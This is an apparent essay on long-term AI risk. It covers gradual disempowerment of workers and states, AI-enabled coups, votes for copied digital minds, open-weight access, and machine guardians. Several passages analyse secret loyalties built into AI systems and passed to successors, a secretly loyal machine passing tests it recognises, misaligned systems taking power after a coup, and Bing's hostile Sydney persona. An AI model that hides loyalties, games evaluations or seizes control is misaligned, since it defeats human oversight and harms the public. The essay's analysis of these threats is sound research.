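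She would look for another job long before year 5, but the same thing happens in any job that machines can do. If some clients paid 20% more for a human accountant, her wage would be 20% above the machine's price and would fall just as fast.

With the shares, her income drops by about two-thirds, then recovers and passes its starting level in year 9, whereas without them it keeps falling. Owning capital therefore protects people who have enough of it to get through the years of low income, though it may not protect their influence for as long. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

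Lower prices would help, but not enough for her to keep her old way of life. Suppose she used to spend $80,000 a year, half on things that machines can make for a tenth of the price and half on housing, food and energy that cost the same as before. Her old way of life would now cost $44,000, almost nine times her wages in year 5. It would cost more if machines competed with people for land and energy.

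A task that only people can do has a larger effect on wages. Suppose that an audit takes ten hours, which cost $400 at the old wage, and that the law requires a person to do one of them. In year 5, the nine machine hours cost $22.50. If clients still pay $400, the auditor can earn up to $377.50 for the remaining hour. But this lasts only while auditors are scarce. Each audit now needs a tenth as much human work, so unless clients want ten times as many audits, there won't be enough work for all the auditors, and they will undercut one another. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages similarly rise at first as machines take over tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over the last one.

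Economists might object that people will always have a *comparative advantage* in something, even if machines are better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 50 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook five meals. For each meal, the machine gives up two reports and the person only a fifth of one, so both gain if people cook and machines write.

This is correct, but comparative advantage protects wages only while machine labour is scarce. If chips are so scarce that a machine hour costs $1,000, a meal costs $20 and the cook makes $100 an hour. If a machine hour costs $1, a meal costs two cents and the cook makes ten cents an hour. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in something after the tractor arrived, but farmers stopped keeping them when their work was worth less than their feed.

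### Jobs and pay in 2026

Some American employment figures look like the beginning of this process. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the research groups Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers have mostly hired fewer people rather than laid people off. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements that were entry-level was 3 to 8% below its recent average, while in the whole economy it hardly changed.

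That last comparison is the best evidence that AI is involved. The total is less informative because it depends on what counts as normal. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, extends the 2015–2019 trend and gets a gap twice as large.

The researchers themselves mention other possible causes, such as higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree. Remote work is to blame for the difficulties of young office workers, according to two papers covered in an Axios newsletter. The timing is also hard to explain by AI alone. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of that month, and it was not good enough to replace many people.

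The latest figures, however, show that professional and business services supplied about 70,000 of the 165,000 jobs the economy added in October 2026 (Marketplace, *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround*, 2026). Vacancies in finance and insurance rose by 162,000 that month, and layoffs were near historic lows, according to Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026). One good month could be noise, but machines are evidently not yet replacing office workers at a steady pace.

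Workers' share of US national income has fallen too. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since 1929, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Another official measure fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026).

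AI can have contributed only to the last few years of that decline. *The American Economy Is Growing, But Workers Are Getting A Shrinking Slice* (Hyatt, 2026) lists weaker unions, competition from China and technological change in general among researchers' explanations. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the recent productivity gains behind record profits to a decade of older automation, cautious hiring and capital spending. But *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he saw no reason for the share to stop falling at 50%.

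Even if AI were the main cause, these figures would show only that money had moved from workers to owners, who are also people. Kulveit and colleagues would prefer to measure how many major business decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. A rise in those numbers would be much more direct evidence that human influence was shrinking.

### The state

Governments have often treated people better when they needed something from them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that rulers who wanted a productive workforce and a motivated army had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator depends on police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

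A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police would depend much less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to *rentier states*, which live off oil or similar income and can ignore their populations. Oil money has not had this effect in Norway, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still relies on its citizens to do most of the work. Its experience suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in the state's source of income, but we can't infer from it whether they would survive if the state no longer needed people for anything.

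Elections might continue throughout. Politicians would still make the decisions, but they would ask AI systems what to propose, how to word it and what the existing law meant. Citizens who objected would have trouble finding out who was responsible.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of ideas and habits that compete to spread. Many harmful ideas have spread widely, but the damage has always had a limit, because an ideology that destroys its followers runs out of people to pass it on. This limit weakens if machines can also carry and spread ideas.

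One example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 showed a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but the pattern persists partly because machines reproduce it so easily.

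Human culture could flourish and still lose its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, while the states around them largely ignore their traditions. AI companions that offer unlimited patience and affection could weaken human influence further, because people who get most of their company and news from machines have fewer occasions to join a union or a protest.

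### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on the state to protect people's incomes can backfire, and so can relying on a healthy culture to hold the state accountable. Suppose workers lose their wages and vote for a generous basic income. The government now supports its citizens instead of depending on their taxes, which gives it power over them. Its revenue comes from AI companies, which can threaten to move abroad and can spend their profits on lobbying and persuasion. If voters ask the government to restrain that persuasion, they give it more power over what they read.

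None of this requires a plan. Companies already lobby against regulation that would cost them money, and governments already compete to develop AI. A firm or country that held back alone would lose ground to the others.

The argument about redistribution seems to me the weakest part. Pensioners live largely on payments from the state, and politicians court them because they vote. Dependence on the state is dangerous only if votes stop mattering, so the argument also depends on the claim that a government with automated police and officials could ignore an election. That claim is plausible for some countries, but it has little to do with redistribution.

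### Whether people would defend themselves

People might have their own AI systems to look after their interests. An assistant could read every contract, warn its user about manipulation and negotiate with a landlord's assistant. Kulveit and colleagues propose such delegates as one of several remedies. But an assistant can bargain only with what its user has, so it would have little to offer if the user's work were worth nothing.

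Loyal assistants can also make the problem worse. Suppose two rival firms each earn $10 million a year with people in charge. If one hands its decisions over to machines, it earns $12 million and the other only $4 million. If both do, competition leaves them with $8 million each. Handing over pays better whatever the other firm does, so each owner's assistant, even if perfectly aligned, will recommend it, and both owners will end up poorer. The assistants might instead negotiate an agreement to keep people in charge, but this would work only if each firm could check that the other was keeping its word.

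Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. In the versions by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh, whose accumulative risks end in collapse, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks people would interpret what was happening, organise and resist, perhaps even before the technology arrived. Just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to, the expectation of powerful AI could by itself cause upheaval, which Jedlička calls a *social singularity*.

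Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. Their account of how one loss leads to another is meant to explain why resistance might fail. But Jedlička is right that they describe the pressures towards automation in much more detail than the pressures against it. The bill to ban superintelligence and the proposals to slow AI development both appeared while machines still did only a small part of the world's work.

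A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. People therefore lose leverage as machines replace them, even as the harm becomes easier to see. Upheaval might also end badly, for instance if a frightened government automated its police to keep order.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind most of these scenarios. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. Narayanan and Kapoor mean "normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

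Their prediction depends on distinguishing three stages, which a review on the law site Jotwell illustrates. Creating a better language model is *invention*, turning it into a tool for legal research is *innovation*, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is *diffusion*. Diffusion depends on habits, rules and training, so it moves at a human pace. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model does not reveal whether a product built on it is useful. On this view, AI's effects will take decades to unfold, and institutions will have time to adapt and keep people in control.

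Narayanan and Kapoor restated the thesis in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, presenting it as a worldview that competes with the superintelligence worldview. They note that each can seem self-evident to the people who hold it. Many readers had just warmed to their essay because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, since one product should not change anyone's view of the whole course of AI, and by the same reasoning an impressive model does not refute their thesis.

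The record since then is mixed. Invention has been very fast, as scores on the Remote Labor Index show. Diffusion has been slower, as they expected, and most American employees still do not use AI daily. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is correct.

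Slow diffusion would not rule out gradual disempowerment, which requires no sudden jump in AI ability. It would give people more time to notice and respond, but a process that takes fifty years can still end with nobody in charge. The main disagreement is over whether people will keep supervising AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of people's future work to consist of directing and checking AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to remove the people who do this, because they are slow and cost money. Both sides could test their predictions in the same industries. If hospitals and banks that have used AI for years still employ people who regularly overrule it, Narayanan and Kapoor will have the better case.

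## A few people command most machine intelligence

Even if people keep control of their machines, it matters which people do. Machines could do most of the world's thinking and all obey a president and a few dozen associates, or the owners of one company. People would still control AI, but the rest of humanity would have as little say over the future as it would under machines with goals of their own.

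### Why rulers have needed other people

Every ruler so far has depended on officials, workers and soldiers, who may refuse to obey. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. The KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

This check depends heavily on how many people a plot needs. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 participants, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. If obedient machines replace all but ten of the participants, that chance rises to about 90%.

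Real plotters have better odds than 1 in 23,000, because they choose their companions carefully and can survive a few refusals. Soldiers also watch one another, and those who expect everyone else to obey usually obey too. Human armies have carried out many coups and massacres, so needing other people has never reliably restrained rulers, though it has made them bargain with at least some of the people they rule.

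Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, identify three risk factors for a seizure of power with the help of AI:

- *Personal loyalty.* Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them personally, whatever the law requires.
- *Secret loyalty.* Somebody involved in building a system could make it serve them while it appears to serve everyone. If AI systems help to build their successors, they could pass this loyalty on.
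- *Exclusive access.* A small group could be the only one with AI that is very good at skills such as strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

A head of state needs less secrecy than a company insider, because a government can openly buy machines that obey its leader and justify this as military discipline. An insider commands no army, and would have to wait for other people to put the systems he had secretly compromised into positions of trust.

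Developers could train machines to refuse unlawful orders, which would restore a check that human soldiers have provided. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, also want several groups in society to jointly supervise and control any autonomous military or security force. A robot regiment that needed approval from both the government and a court would be harder to misuse than one that answered to a single general.

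The difficult cases arise when people disagree about what is lawful. After a disputed election, both candidates may claim to be commander-in-chief, and the machines would have to obey one of them or neither. A human army might split, which would at least leave each side unsure of winning. A thousand copies of one system would probably all reach the same conclusion, so whoever shaped its understanding of the constitution years earlier might have decided the outcome.

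### When such rule would be an existential catastrophe

Tyranny has been common without being an existential catastrophe, because tyrannies end. Rulers die, their heirs quarrel, and subjects or neighbours eventually overthrow the regime.

AI could weaken all of these limits. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) think that ageing might stop limiting human lifespans not long after superintelligence arrives, so a dictator might not die of old age. Bostrom and Shulman expect that exact copies of minds committed to a set of rules could make institutions extremely stable. The rules might protect minorities or renounce war, but they might also preserve a tyranny. A despot who was harder to overthrow would also have less need to please the wider elite, let alone the public.

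If a regime has a 5% chance of falling each year, it has only a 0.6% chance of lasting a century. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the regime has a 90% chance of lasting a century but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Even a regime fifty times as durable as an ordinary one would probably end within a thousand years. Its rule would be permanent only if the yearly chance kept falling towards zero, or if the rulers destroyed something nobody could restore.

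The loss would also have to be drastic, which depends on what the rulers did with their power. If a small group kept everybody rich and left their private lives alone, people would be in much the same position as the comfortable humans who have no say, and definitions differ on whether that is an existential catastrophe. If the group starved everyone it had no use for, that would be an existential catastrophe under any definition, unless something of comparable value replaced what was lost.

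Some people would accept rule by a few as a lesser evil than rule by indifferent machines. Even a selfish dictator probably wants other people around, and may become more generous or have heirs who are. But human rulers can also be cruel, and the worst human dictatorships could be worse than extinction. Some tyrants have enjoyed keeping their victims alive and suffering, which a machine whose only goal is making paperclips has no reason to do.

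Rule by a few might also seem a lesser evil than the cheap means of mass destruction that Nielsen fears, but this is a reason to favour a dictator only if nobody better can gain the power to act in time. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, as one option, favouring paths that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if cooperation failed. That actor could be an alliance of democracies.

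The lesser-evil argument also assumes that the rulers' machines are obedient. A participant in the forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who seize power with AI have to trust it and cannot easily use other people to keep it in check. A coup would make it easier for misaligned systems to take power. This objection is strong because the officials and soldiers whom the plotters replaced might have noticed that something was wrong. A dictatorship might therefore be a step toward a machine takeover.

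### Votes that depend on ability

Democracies limit concentrated power mainly by giving everyone a vote, and machines raise the question of who should count as everyone. Hernández-Orallo asked whether some rights, such as voting, should depend on what a being can do and how it tends to act.

In 1861, John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes. He argued that voters exercise power over others, and that we expect people with such power to be competent. Southern US states later showed how such rules can go wrong when they used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Local officials chose the questions and judged the answers.

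Voting lets people defend their own interests, so competence is not the only reason to give someone a vote. If it were, machines would have a stronger claim than people as soon as they understood economics and law better. But a machine could know more about people's interests than they do without caring about those interests. Patients likewise decide whether to have an operation, even when the doctor understands their bodies far better than they do.

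Suppose a country has 10 million voters, each with an ability of 1 on a scale that everybody accepts. (No such scale exists, which is a further problem for ability-weighted votes.) The table shows the share of votes that machines would get in two cases. In the first, a single machine has an ability of 30 million. In the second, 30 million copies of a machine each have an ability of 1.

| Voting rule | One brilliant machine | 30 million ordinary copies |
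|---|---|---|
| Votes in proportion to ability | 75% | 75% |
| One vote for anyone who passes a test | Almost none | 75% |
| One vote shared among all copies of a mind | Almost none | Almost none |
| One vote for each human | None | None |

Weighting votes by ability fails in both cases. Mill would have added a limit, because he thought educated voters should never be able to outvote everyone else by themselves. But a machine limited to 49% of the votes would still win whenever one in fifty human voters agreed with it.

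If every mind that meets a pass mark gets one vote, a machine that scores a million times the pass mark still gets only one, but each of its copies gets one too. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that democratic principles would entitle fast-multiplying digital minds to political control once they formed a huge majority, and that they could then rewrite the system of property rights. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. Otherwise, if a few people owned most of the chips, they could create enough voters to decide elections.

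### Sharing a vote among copies

Shulman and Bostrom try to avoid prejudice against machines by asking what we would do if humans could multiply as easily as machines can. If people could put garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, governments would surely limit how many they made. If people could duplicate themselves, we would presumably change the constitution to stop whichever side could buy the most clones from winning every election.

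They suggest, among other things, that anyone who makes copies of themselves should share one vote with those copies. A person who made nine copies would then have a tenth of a vote, and so would each copy. Nobody would gain political power by copying themselves, and the same rule would apply to humans and machines.

The rule is harder to apply to minds that are similar but not identical. After ten years of different experiences, two copies may disagree about everything, and it seems unfair to give each only a fraction of a vote. A company could also make a million slightly different minds and deny that any of them were copies. Requiring creators to share their votes with every mind they made would close this loophole, but then no new digital mind would ever have a full vote. Minds made by a company would have no vote at all, because the company has none to share, and that seems unjust if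 they are persons, though right if they are tools.

Reserving the vote for humans is simpler and would give people the most protection in the short run. The objection is that earlier societies excluded other groups with similar confidence. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, notes that Roman law treated slaves as property and that English law treated a husband and wife as one person, the husband. He also warns that if machines only simulate feeling, comparing them with oppressed people can trivialise what those people achieved.

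Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and none should at present. He worries that human owners would use them to avoid responsibility. If a self-driving car were legally responsible for its own accidents, victims would have to claim damages from a car that owned nothing. A government could similarly blame an unlawful arrest on the machine that carried it out. Legal personality would not by itself give AI systems a vote, since companies are legal persons and cannot vote.

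If voting rights depended on behaviour, independence would matter more than intelligence. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone defended property qualifications for voting by arguing that very poor people had no will of their own and would vote as others told them. The secret ballot was a better answer to this problem, because it stopped landlords from checking whether their tenants had obeyed.

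It would not work for machines, because their makers could train them to support one party before election day. Examiners could try to test whether a machine would defy its maker, but models already recognise many tests, and a secretly loyal machine would have an incentive to pass. Until examiners can reliably detect such loyalties, giving machines the vote risks giving their makers extra votes.

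### A right to be enhanced, and not to be

Hernández-Orallo also asked whether there should be a universal right to be enhanced and not to be enhanced. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to exceed human limits, defend a similar right they call *morphological freedom*. It would let people change themselves as they wish, provided they don't interfere with anyone else's freedom to do the same.

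The right to enhance one's mind can conflict with the right to refuse enhancement. If a hundred people apply for a job and ninety have improved their memories, the other ten can refuse the treatment only if they are willing to stay unemployed. Weighting votes by ability would increase the pressure to accept enhancement, because people who declined it would also lose political power.

In this scenario, the right *not* to be changed may matter more. Bostrom and Shulman list pressures on people to alter their minds, from employers, religious authorities, political movements and friends. They are particularly concerned about pressure to adopt extreme loyalty to a faction, and about governments that might instil loyalty by force. Such a change can last because someone who has become perfectly loyal no longer wants to reverse it. A regime with that technology could make its human soldiers as obedient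 as machines, so it would not need to replace them.

A right to be enhanced would help spread ability more widely, but enhanced people probably could not keep up with machines. An embryo chosen for its genes takes about twenty years to become an adult. In that time, a machine whose ability doubled every year would become about a million times as capable.

Drugs and implants could work sooner, but neurons are slow. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer chips run millions of times faster than neurons fire, and they think digital minds could probably run at least thousands of times faster than human minds, given enough hardware. If machines thought a thousand times faster than people, doubling the speed of human thought would still leave machines five hundred times faster.

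People could keep pace by becoming digital, if that is possible. They would then run as fast as the hardware allowed. But the problem of copying would return, and whoever controlled the hardware could pause or alter them.

The most practical form of enhancement is to give people AI assistants, which millions already have, but the added ability depends on a supplier. A lawyer who does five times as much work with an AI model returns to her old pace as soon as the company, or a government, withdraws it. AI assistants therefore spread the use of intelligence widely but leave a few people in command of it.

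### Sharing intelligence among many

Hernández-Orallo also asks whether intelligence should remain shared among many independent individuals. The case for sharing it is that anyone who wants to dominate the rest then has to persuade or defeat many others. Independence matters here because the variance of intelligence depends on how we count copies. A billion people who rely on one company's model do not have independent intelligence if the company can change the model for all of them overnight.

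*Open-weight* models are more independent in this respect. Their developers publish the *weights*, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a model without permission. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions that users can also adapt these models to their needs and collaborate on them more easily.

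Publishing a model's weights gives everyone who can run it access to the same quality of intelligence, but the quantity they can use depends on how many chips they own. A student might run one copy while a large company runs a million, so their shares of cognitive capacity remain very unequal.

Wide access also arms people who want to do harm. Suppose one person in ten million would kill as many people as possible if it were easy. A billion users would include about a hundred such people, while a vetted group of 10,000 would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of including one. But restricting access to the vetted group makes a seizure of power more likely, because its members are in the best position to attempt one.

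Safeguards cannot remove this conflict if users can strip them out or developers never add them. The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The model refused none of them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes the test and adds that no laboratory can enforce a safeguard once the weights are public.

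Programmers who repair a security flaw in open-source software often publish the repair before most users receive it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that a later version, GLM-5.3, used such repairs to build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click.

The same ability lets defenders find their own flaws, so wide access favours whichever side can act faster. A browser company can release a fix within days of learning that attackers are reading its code. Defending against a new disease takes longer, because it may require a vaccine, factories to produce it and months of vaccination. The case for sharing AI widely is therefore stronger for most office work than for designing viruses.

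Access could also be shared among many institutions without being given to everyone. If fifty governments, universities and companies each had a leading model and none had most of the chips, a would-be dictator would face many capable opponents, and far fewer people could make a weapon than if everyone had access. Countries similarly divide power among courts, parliaments and regional governments without giving every citizen heavy weapons. The arrangement would fail if the fifty colluded, or if they all bought from one supplier whose products had a secret loyalty built in.

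### Measuring the balance

Hernández-Orallo asked how necessary measurements are to keep an equilibrium, and wrote in a 2017 blog post that measurement is crucial for governance as well as for science. For example, suppose three rivals hold 45%, 30% and 25% of the world's cognitive capacity. The two weaker rivals hold 55% between them and can resist the strongest together. If the strongest actually holds 55%, they can't, so a measurement error of ten percentage points could leave the loss of balance undetected.

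Measurement is still far from this standard. For example, the gap between open-weight models and *closed* ones, which only their developers can run directly, is a rough sign of how much more ability the leading companies have than everyone else. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match earlier scores of the best closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

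Other measurements give larger gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for the first part of 2026. In October, it put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. An earlier cybersecurity comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covered different models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

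The measured gap depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely explanation is that developers can train their models on public questions or similar ones. If so, the private tests are the better guide, and published estimates of three or four months may be too low.

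All these figures also exclude models that the leading companies have built but not released. People inside those companies may be further ahead of the public than outside testers can tell, and this possible gap matters most when assessing the danger of exclusive access.

To keep a balance, a regulator would have to measure each system's ability and also know who owns the chips, what each system is running, and whom it really obeys. Owners would resist inspections that exposed their secrets. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that would have full access to a computer, report whether anything illegal was happening there, and then erase its other memories of the visit. Everyone could examine the inspector's program beforehand, but they would have to be sure that the same program carried out the inspection.

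Good measurements could prevent some wars. Rendall and colleagues warn that secret cyberattacks might lead a country into a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems. They think AI could also help monitor arms agreements. But accurate measurements could also lead a country to attack. If it learned that it would fall hopelessly behind in a year, it might strike while it still had a chance, whereas uncertainty might have made it wait. Measurement is most useful when it comes with an agreement about what the weaker side will get if it doesn't attack.

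### Who gets the strongest models

The companies that build the strongest models already decide who may use them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, so that they could use it to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

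Anthropic has since sold some of its models in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released in November, are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The public gets most of the model's intelligence without its most dangerous uses, and Anthropic decides which organisations to trust with those.

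Some critics think such restrictions are pointless. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) read this as an admission that governments could no longer keep AI's hacking powers away from malicious users.

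Uren is right that restrictions cannot keep an ability scarce for long if others publish models that have it. But Epoch AI's figure of a six-to-seven-month gap in cybersecurity dates from October, four months after his article, so restrictions can still delay an ability's spread. The delay has little value unless defenders use it to repair their software. It helps much less against a seizure of power, because the danger there comes from the people with early access.

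The US government has also begun to influence who gets the strongest models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could access them up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

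Licensing can make it harder for a company to seize power, because officials learn about a powerful model before the company has had long to use it alone. But it can also make it easier for the government to seize power. An executive branch that sees every leading model early, and can decide who else gets it, has some of the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about.

Legislatures and courts could reduce this danger if they knew the terms on which officials approve or delay a model. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). There may be good security reasons to keep test results secret, but it is harder to see why the rules should be secret, since outsiders need them to judge whether the government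 treats every company alike or rewards those that do as it asks.

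## Machines as guardians or successors of humanity

If we cannot trust any government or company with this much power, we might give it to a superintelligent machine that would use it for everyone's good. Such a machine could act as humanity's guardian by keeping the peace, curing diseases and stopping any person or any other machine from seizing control. Some people hope for this, while others hope that machines will succeed humanity and that people will eventually die out or dwindle to a small minority.

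The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined machines partly as guardians and partly as successors. According to *The Futurist* (1999), he expected robots to do all our work and give us a long, idyllic retirement, starting as early as 2050. But he also thought they might surpass us so far that we ended up like pets or animals in a nature preserve.

### Working out what people want

A guardian would need to know what is good for people, and their present wishes are a poor guide, because people want things that harm them and often disagree. In 2004, Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and that it should act only where these improved wishes agreed. He called such wishes humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. For example, if a patient asked for a medicine without knowing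 that it would poison her, such a guardian would give her one that worked.

People pursue health, safety, long lives, wealth and knowledge when they can, so we can guess that such a guardian would provide these, among other things. It could also solve problems that nobody can solve alone. For example, if every country would rather disarm than stay armed, but none dares to go first, the guardian could disarm them all at the same time.

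But people also want control over their own lives, and they might still want it after long reflection. A guardian that did what they wanted would then have to give its power back, except perhaps the power to prevent wars and dangerous inventions. It would have to give up that power too if people, on reflection, preferred to run the risk themselves. Perhaps they would choose to keep the guardian instead. Nobody knows what they would choose, and the guardian itself would be the one working it out.

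A guardian machine would also have to decide whose wishes to include. Over the centuries, people have come to care about larger groups, from the band and the village to the nation and, at least in principle, all of humanity. A guardian built in 1700 might have permanently excluded people we now include, and one built today might leave out animals or machines that our descendants would have included.

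### Humans who serve ants

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that a mind can usefully direct a much more capable one. Humans cannot give examples of options that no human could think of, so in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow made humans serve them. He tells the story through seven short memoirs by these humans, who live under different rules.

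| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tasks that ants understand | They build bridges and spear anteaters, but never develop science, and a disease destroys the colonies. |
| Anything that brings them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside the colonies so that they can kill them. |
| The usual tasks, with science in their spare time | They identify a deadly fungus but do nothing about it. |
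| Give the ants information, but not act | They can tell the ants where predators are, but cannot explain infection. |
| Act on their own theories, but only in ways that ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away from the colony, but may not use an antifungal. |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill as it is | They spread through the galaxy to protect the ants, which stay in the same hills on Earth. |
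| Whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans understand | A council debates the ants' hypothetical wishes and sends some of them off at nearly the speed of light. |

Time passes more slowly for the ants on the spaceship in the last memoir, so they can watch other colonies develop faster. At 99.5% of the speed of light, about ten years would pass at home for each year on the ship. No ant ever asked for this, and Conitzer doubts there is any fact about whether ants would want it, since an ant that understood relativity would be a very different creature. The council could simply maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be following its own idea of what is good for ants.

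If an improved version of a person differs enough from the actual one, its wishes may be poor evidence of what the actual person wants. This is a serious problem for coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly the council's method.

Conitzer asks whether we would be wise to want a superintelligence to serve us, and expressly leaves aside whether it *ought* to. The ants fare badly in most versions of that service. In the memoir about the galaxy, the service also burdens the servants, as countless humans spend their lives protecting one species on one planet. Conitzer warns that our sympathy for these humans may mislead us, since they stand for machines, and serving us would not burden machines that feel nothing.

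The comparison with ants probably makes our position look worse than it is. A patient who knows no pharmacology can still ask for "whatever cures this" and tell afterwards whether she feels better. Ants can't make such a request. Conitzer accepts that language, culture and help from AI may extend human understanding much further, but he sees no reason to be confident that nothing important will remain out of reach. He points out that people still have little intuitive understanding of quantum theory a century after physicists developed it. Yet engineers use it every day, so people can make good use of things they don't fully grasp. It is harder when people must choose ends as well as means, because they can't say whether they want a kind of life they are unable to imagine.

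Conitzer thinks we might feel safer leaving decisions to a superintelligence if there are objective facts about right and wrong for it to discover. But doing what is right might not be good for us, as in Bostrom's example of a perfectly moral machine that replaces people. Conitzer imagines a superintelligence discovering that it is right to let humanity gradually go extinct and fill the universe with a society of lizards.

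### The pets of kind owners

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that the arrival of a machine guardian would be a disaster even if it understood us perfectly and treated us well. He starts from a remark Marvin Minsky made in 1970 about computers that had taken control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow objects to our being pets at all, whereas most people who worry about this future ask how to make sure that the owners are kind.

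He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom. In Pettit's view, one agent *dominates* another if it can interfere arbitrarily in some of the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering agent to follow the interests of those affected, as they judge them. A master therefore dominates a slave even if he never gives an order, because he could give one at any time.

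Sparrow considers several ways in which a friendly machine might avoid dominating us:

- It might interfere only for our good. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator.
- It might consult us and carry out our decisions. But citizens are free under a government only if they can ultimately overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.
- Its makers might guarantee that it would never *want* to harm us. Sparrow replies that it still could if it wanted to, so we would still depend on its will.
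- They might make it impossible for the machine ever to want this. Sparrow doubts that anyone could do so, or that a machine with such limits would be a genuine agent. Fixing its motives would also be dangerous if it had misunderstood our interests.

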